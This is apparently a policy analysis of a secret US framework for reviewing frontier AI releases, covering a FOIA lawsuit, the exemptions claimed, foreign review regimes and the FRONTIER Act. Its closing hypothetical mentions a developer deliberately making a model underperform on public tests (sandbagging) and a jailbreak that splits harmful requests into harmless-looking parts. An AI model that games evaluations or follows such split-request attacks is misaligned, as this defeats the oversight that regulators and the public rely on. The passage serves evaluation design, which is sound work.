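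Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington, asking it to order a search by September 15 and the release of all non-exempt records by September 30. In its memorandum, the group argues that each new model release under the framework applies rules the public cannot examine in time to matter. It cites earlier cases in which the same court ordered quick disclosure, such as the 2006 case on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping. Protect Democracy's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), lists six supporting declarations, including one from California state senator Josh Becker, whose legislature was voting on AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

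Protect Democracy requested details of the unclassified arrangements, such as the terms of participation and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Its complaint excludes the classified benchmark and the coverage threshold from the request. This was a sensible choice, since the case for hiding test tasks is far stronger than that for hiding the rules on access.

The science office had sent a first batch of 132 pages by mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had redacted almost everything. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, who directs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the correspondence.

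The two sides then agreed to narrow the request, according to Bot Mutiny. Their joint report to the court on September 15 limited it to the framework's text, the terms that companies received for GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. Protect Democracy thus gave up its broader request for the names of companies participating in the review, and it might not learn them even if it wins everything it still seeks.

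### The October index

The government answered on October 30 with a letter covering all four agencies and with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The Information reports that the administration declined to produce the documents "despite an agreement" in September. But narrowing a request doesn't normally waive the government's exemptions, so the refusal may not have broken the agreement.

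Bot Mutiny gives these details of the 30 records, which total 60 pages:

| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The draft order is the only record the government cites for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It reportedly includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The signed order names no statute and rests on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". There may be no separate legal opinion on the framework, or the agencies' search may have missed one. A government would need a specific statute to compel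 companies to submit models, but it hardly needs one to accept models that companies submit willingly.

The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or written terms may exist that the search missed.

### How strong the exemptions look

Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government applies it only to the messages about trusted partners. The partners' names reportedly came from customer lists, which businesses ordinarily keep private, so this is probably the government's easiest claim to defend. But officials also decided which partners to clear, and those decisions are less obviously a company's confidential information.

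Exemption 3 covers material that another statute requires agencies to withhold. Here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of cyber threats and defenses that companies share with it. The act applies poorly to the seven-page framework, which the government wrote itself and which apparently sets out a procedure for reviewing models. Protect Democracy had cited the same act in arguing for speed, because parts of the act were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them.

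Exemption 5 covers internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government invokes the attorney-client privilege and the deliberative process privilege, which protects officials' advice before a decision. The deliberative process privilege suits a draft order but fits a finished framework badly, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that it does not cover the policies an agency applies. Lawyers call these policies the agency's "working law", and a main purpose of the working law doctrine is to prevent secret law.

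If an agency uses a document to make decisions, the possibility of later changes shouldn't make it a draft. Otherwise, any policy that officials might revise could stay secret indefinitely. The government could reply that the framework was unfinished. On August 4, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that companies were reviewing "the current draft of the proposal". The next day, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, a story in The Daily Signal, gave the document's "evolving nature" as one defense of the secrecy. Yet an official had told Axios that the framework was complete, and officials were clearing partners into September.

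The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which is harder to overcome because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. The Justice Department is using it to withhold a legal memo on the jet that Qatar gave the United States. In a related case over a memo on boat strikes, a federal judge rejected the attorney-client and deliberative claims but was still considering the presidential one, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

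Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request for the framework, told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege". That is probably too broad, since an agency can hold a document that reflects advice to the president. But a framework that officials give to AI companies as working instructions looks less like advice than a memo on whether to accept a jet does. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in the same Washington court warned against governing by secret law and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely within the government.

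### The August remark and the classified framework

The government now applies Exemption 1, which covers classified information, to the whole framework. In August, a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that the administration would not necessarily broadcast "things" to everyone just because they were unclassified. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. Protect Democracy relied on both the order and the official's remark when it described the framework as unclassified.

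The remark is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the official spoke of "things" and did not explicitly call the seven-page document unclassified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's argument that national security tests could contain classified information. One classified paragraph would make the whole framework a classified document, although the agency would normally have to release the rest. But the agencies claim that they cannot separate out any releasable passage, which is a strong claim about seven pages that include rules on access and timing.

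Officials may also have classified the document after the remark. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that sets out the classification system, allows an agency to classify information after someone has requested it under FOIA. The agency must then decide document by document, with a senior official taking part, and it may not classify information that has already been properly released to the public. The order also forbids classifying information to hide a violation of law or to avoid embarrassment. If the framework was unclassified on August 3, the court could reasonably ask who classified it, when and why.

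The companies' access to the document is probably better evidence of whether it was classified than the remark is. People normally need a security clearance to read classified information. If executives without clearances read the full document on August 4, it was presumably unclassified that day, or officials broke their own rules. Officials may instead have shown the executives an unclassified summary, or admitted only cleared staff. According to Bot Mutiny, the government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The 2009 order uses "exceptionally grave" damage to define top secret information and "serious" damage to define secret information, so the letter's phrase matches neither level exactly. If it means top secret, very few people at the companies could have read the text.

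The 28 messages raise the same problem. Bot Mutiny describes them as emails, apart from one Commerce letter, and officials may not send classified information through ordinary email, though they could have used a secure system that reached only cleared employees. A list can also become classified because names that are harmless individually reveal something sensitive together, such as which power companies received a powerful hacking tool first. That might explain why the complete list is secret, but the reasoning is harder to apply to a message that clears a single partner.

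A judge can resolve much of this by reading the framework in private, as the *Gilmore* court did with the identification directive, although courts usually give considerable weight to officials' sworn statements about national security. On November 6, Bot Mutiny reported finding no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed. If Protect Democracy wins, the court can order the agencies to release the framework, but it cannot use a FOIA suit to strike the framework down or undo decisions officials made under it.

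## Reviews that publish some parts and withhold others

A court can order officials to release a document, but it cannot design a review or decide which parts should be public. Export officials, Chinese internet regulators and British AI testers each publish different parts of their reviews, and several American proposals would determine which parts are public for frontier models. These approaches can be compared by whether a developer can predict that its model is covered, whether an adversary can learn anything useful, and whether an outsider can check that the government treats similar companies alike.

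### Encryption: a public number and a private assessment

De Mooy bases her model on American export controls. She writes that for decades the government published thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its own assessment methods classified. Bit length is the length of the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try.

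The Commerce Department's export regulations control products that use the same key to encrypt and decrypt data if the key is longer than 56 bits. An engineer can quickly check the key length. For many products above the threshold, the exporter classifies its own product and files a yearly report. For more sensitive products, the exporter must send technical details to Commerce, with a copy to the NSA, and wait 30 days. If Commerce has not objected by then, the exporter may generally ship.

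This is close to what De Mooy wants for frontier models, including the default at the end of the 30 days. But officials can put a request on hold, and days on hold do not count toward the 30. Outsiders also can't compare how different companies are treated, because Commerce keeps individual applications confidential.

The 56-bit threshold is out of date. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export only 40-bit encryption, so they sold weaker "export-grade" versions abroad. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. Ordinary products now use 128 bits or more, so nearly all of them exceed the threshold, and the exceptions mostly determine which ones are controlled. The weak versions also remained in use after the rule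 that led to them had ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use export-grade keys.

Companies can quickly design around a public number, as Nvidia did with US chip controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a processing threshold and a data-transfer threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 was legal and still very good for training AI, and the department took a year to close the gap. A public screen is much safer when a company can stay under it only by reducing the dangerous ability itself.

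### China: published pass rates and unpublished questions

Chinese regulators require companies to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. A national standards committee published detailed criteria for the assessment, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in 2025. The figures here are from the 2024 document.

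The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each group, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first and no more than 5 percent of the second. The 5 percent limit prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse almost everything.

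A company that writes the test questions for its own model has an incentive to make them easy. Regulators can counter this by testing the model before they register it with their own questions, which they don't have to publish.

Even when the questions are confidential, a published pass rate and sample size let a developer calculate how much margin it needs. If the pass rate is 90 percent, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 90 percent has about an even chance of failing on 1,000 random questions. At a true rate of 91.5 percent, the chance of failing is only about 5 percent. The developer therefore needs a margin of about one and a half percentage points, provided that the regulators' questions are no harder than its own. If they are hard enough to lower the model's rate by three points, the model will probably fail, and the developer can't find that out in advance.

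China's internet regulator publishes lists of the services it has registered, which show which companies passed, but it withholds the scores and the applications that failed. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a favored company got an easier review.

The main objection to copying the standard is that it is partly an instrument of censorship, since its first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values". Its pass rates are also too lenient for dangerous answers. A service that gives an unacceptable answer one time in ten may be tolerable if the answer is rude, but not if it explains how to make a pathogen. Another government could also publish the pass rates and keep the questions private, but it would need much stricter pass rates.

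### Britain: selected results

Britain's AI Security Institute, which isn't a regulator, tests models that developers share voluntarily. In 2024 it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent developers from manipulating the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or sensitive information.

In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute published results for five leading models but identified them only by color, so readers could not tell which company had made each one. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart published reports on two named models, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and compared their scores with those of earlier models. The institute has also released Inspect, its evaluation software, so anyone can use the same tools with different questions.

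A developer can't predict from any of this whether the institute will test its model, but that matters less than in the American review because the institute has no power to delay a release. The word "selected" is the weakness, because if the institute publishes nothing about a model, an outsider can't tell whether it found nothing, found something alarming, or never tested the model. Car safety testing is easier to follow. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), federal researchers crash cars into walls, analyze the data, share it with the public and set national standards.

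### De Mooy's public screen

De Mooy would keep the government's tests classified but publish a computing or capability screen so developers know whether to expect a review. Officials would also state in unclassified form which kinds of capability trigger designation, how much evidence they need, and how the NSA director decides. The director would still determine which models are covered, but a different authority would hear appeals.

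She would have officials combine the screen with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, and information about how widely a developer plans to release its model, including whether it will publish the weights. Officials would also have the authority to update the criteria. This is a sensible way to keep the criteria from becoming outdated, but each update makes the screen less predictable for developers already training a model.

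De Mooy's rule that a model may be released when the review period ends could force understaffed reviewers to let a model through without examining it properly. She would let the government continue a restriction if it names a legal authority and gives its reasons, but reviewers who have not finished testing may have no reasons to give. A short extension for a stated cause, recorded publicly, would reduce this risk but make launches somewhat harder to plan.

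De Mooy also considers what happens when officials ignore the rules, which most of the other proposals neglect. If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. They would also keep a public log of waivers and extensions, and repeated failures could end the program unless Congress renewed it. Outsiders could use the log and the yearly statistics to at least ask why one company waited ten days and another forty.

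The review would remain voluntary. De Mooy suggests rewarding companies by letting them say that their models completed it. Some customers would read "completed" as "passed", so the government would need to explain the difference.

### An outside assessor and criteria for partners

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026) focuses on who holds which powers. Under its interpretation of Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

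The paper proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, do research for the government under long-term contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies with cleared staff would still make the final decision. The paper compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use.

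The benchmark would stay secret, and a developer could predict coverage no better than before. But NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organization performs. A regional water company could then use the criteria to see whether it had a case for early access. At present, it would have to hope that a developer nominated it.

The paper acknowledges that adding another assessor takes time and money, but argues that this is manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. A harder objection is that the centers are independent of the AI companies but not of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. Such an assessor could catch a faulty test question but might be slower to report that its sponsor had favored one company over another.

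### The September letter

In their September 9 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations ask for less than De Mooy does, which may be why Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen both signed it. Gold (2026) writes in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that pressure to publish had increased after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

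The signatories want the White House to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, though they accept that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They also argue that Congress needs the framework because legislators are writing their own rules for frontier models and can hardly improve on a process they have not seen.

The letter does not propose a new decision-maker, a deadline or an appeal. It also does not specify which portions may stay secret, so the White House could release a heavily redacted text and claim to have met the request. If the text is as vague as reported, publishing it would help smaller developers less than the signatories hope.

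### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require companies with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan. Before each release, they would also have to disclose which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did about it. Licensed auditors would check every six months whether the companies were following their plans, and CAISI would oversee the system.

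Most of the opposition concerned a different part of the draft, which would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes objections from the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later led the September letter. Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft, but House Democratic leaders on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

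The sponsors then split the legislation into separate bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17. The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on July 23 and its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

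The coverage thresholds are public and come in three tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a very large frontier developer, the revenue and spending thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company that spends heavily but earns little would be exempt from the earlier draft's fuller duties but not from this bill's.

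The compute threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could become too high. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review it at least every two years and publish the conclusion, but could raise the threshold and not lower it. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given hacking ability each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it. Developers would get at least 180 days' notice of any increase, though they need that much less than notice of a decrease.

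The bill's outcome standard requires a very large developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it, and a licensed private verifier judges whether the developer has done so. The standard is public but hard to apply. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The model is acceptable if the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 percent, since the expected loss is $10 billion, but not if the chance is 0.5 percent, which raises the expected loss to $25 billion. No current test can distinguish between these two probabilities, so the result might depend on which verifier judges the model.

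Verifiers would submit their benchmarks and methods to the Under Secretary, but the bill does not require anyone to publish them. Developers would publish each verifier's report within 30 days, with redactions, and would have to describe and justify what they removed. Officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad. The bill exempts the full report from the Freedom of Information Act, so members of the public could not request it.

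The bill's emergency powers come with stricter procedures than officials followed in the June action against Anthropic. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The order would have to state its preliminary basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, see all the information the Secretary relied on, and require the Secretary to prove the case. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

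These protections have two gaps. First, the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's suspension lasted less than three weeks, so it would have fit inside the provisional period, and the public would have been entitled to see the decision lifting it but not the order itself. Second, the bill makes emergency orders the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but a future secretary could arguably still use export controls by citing possible foreign military use, as Lutnick did.

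Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill also does not require officials to publish the existing federal framework, so a company could be subject to both a public law and a secret review.

By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the old Congress ends in early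 January. Any new version will still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

| Arrangement | Can a developer predict coverage? | What can an adversary learn? | Can an outsider check equal treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption controls | Yes, from the key length | How to build just under the threshold | Hardly, since applications are confidential |
| Chinese standard | Mostly, though "public opinion" is broad | The kinds of risk and the pass rates | Partly, from lists of registered services |
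| UK institute | No, but it can't block a release | Little beyond the published scores | Partly, from selected results |
| De Mooy | Roughly, from the public screen | Which abilities worry officials | Partly, from statistics and the log |
| Federation of American Scientists | No | Who qualifies for early access | Only for the choice of partners |
| September letter | Only if the released text is specific | Depends on the redactions | Depends on the redactions |
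| FRONTIER Act | Yes, from compute and accounts | Little, if redactions work | Partly, from reports and final orders |

### One model through a mixed review

Suppose the government combines these ideas. It publishes 100 hacking tasks based on flaws that software makers have already repaired, and asks developers to submit any model that solves at least 30. It also has 100 secret tasks of similar difficulty. A model that solves at least 40 of those is covered, and the government publishes this threshold too. All the figures are invented.

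Partway through training a new model, a firm of sixty people runs the public tasks on a checkpoint, which solves 22. The firm expects the finished model to do better, so it adds 30 days to its schedule and postpones announcing a launch date. The finished model solves 34. Its training data may have included some of the repaired flaws, but if that inflated the score, the only harm would be an unnecessary review.

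On day 1, officials confirm in writing that they have working access, which starts the clock. They run the secret tasks on government computers so that the firm can't read them. On day 6, they tell the firm that its model solved 43 of the tasks and is therefore covered. The firm learns both its score and the threshold, so it knows that a slightly weaker version might not have been covered. A cleared outside assessor checks the failed tasks for faulty scoring.

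The reviewers also compare the two scores. With 100 tasks in each set, a gap of nine points could easily be chance. A rival might have trained its model to fail the public tasks, so that it solves 18 of them but would solve 43 of the secret ones. That gap would be very unlikely to be chance, but reviewers would never see it if they tested only the models developers submit. They therefore need permission to test a random sample of models that score below the screen, so developers must agree to this in advance or Congress must require it.

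Next, the reviewers test the safeguards with 200 secret attempts at misuse. Under the published outcome standard, the firm may proceed if no more than four succeed, but nine do. On day 14, the firm receives a written explanation that the safeguards fail when a user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The explanation does not include the prompts.

The firm improves its filter, and on day 22 the reviewers make 200 new attempts, of which three succeed. They need new attempts because the firm might otherwise block only the old ones. They also need to limit retests, because a firm that changed nothing would have about a one in twenty chance of passing a single retest by luck, and about a one in seven chance of passing at least one of three.

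On day 24, officials decide the release can proceed and give their reasons, and the model goes to trusted partners chosen under published criteria. If the retest had failed, officials could have allowed the release with conditions, and the firm could have appealed to a different authority with access to the secret attempts. If officials had not decided by day 30, the firm could have gone ahead unless they invoked a specific law.

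The yearly statistics show one covered model, a 24-day review, one retest and a decision to proceed. An inspector general with clearance can check the 43 and the three, which a journalist can't, and can also look up whether a larger company with nine successful attacks had to fix its filter before proceeding.

By the following spring, most new models solve more than 30 of the public tasks, including many that do poorly on the secret ones. Officials publish a harder set and give 180 days' notice. The firm will finish its next model in three months, so the old screen will still apply, and the model will probably have to take a secret test that it would have avoided under the new screen.
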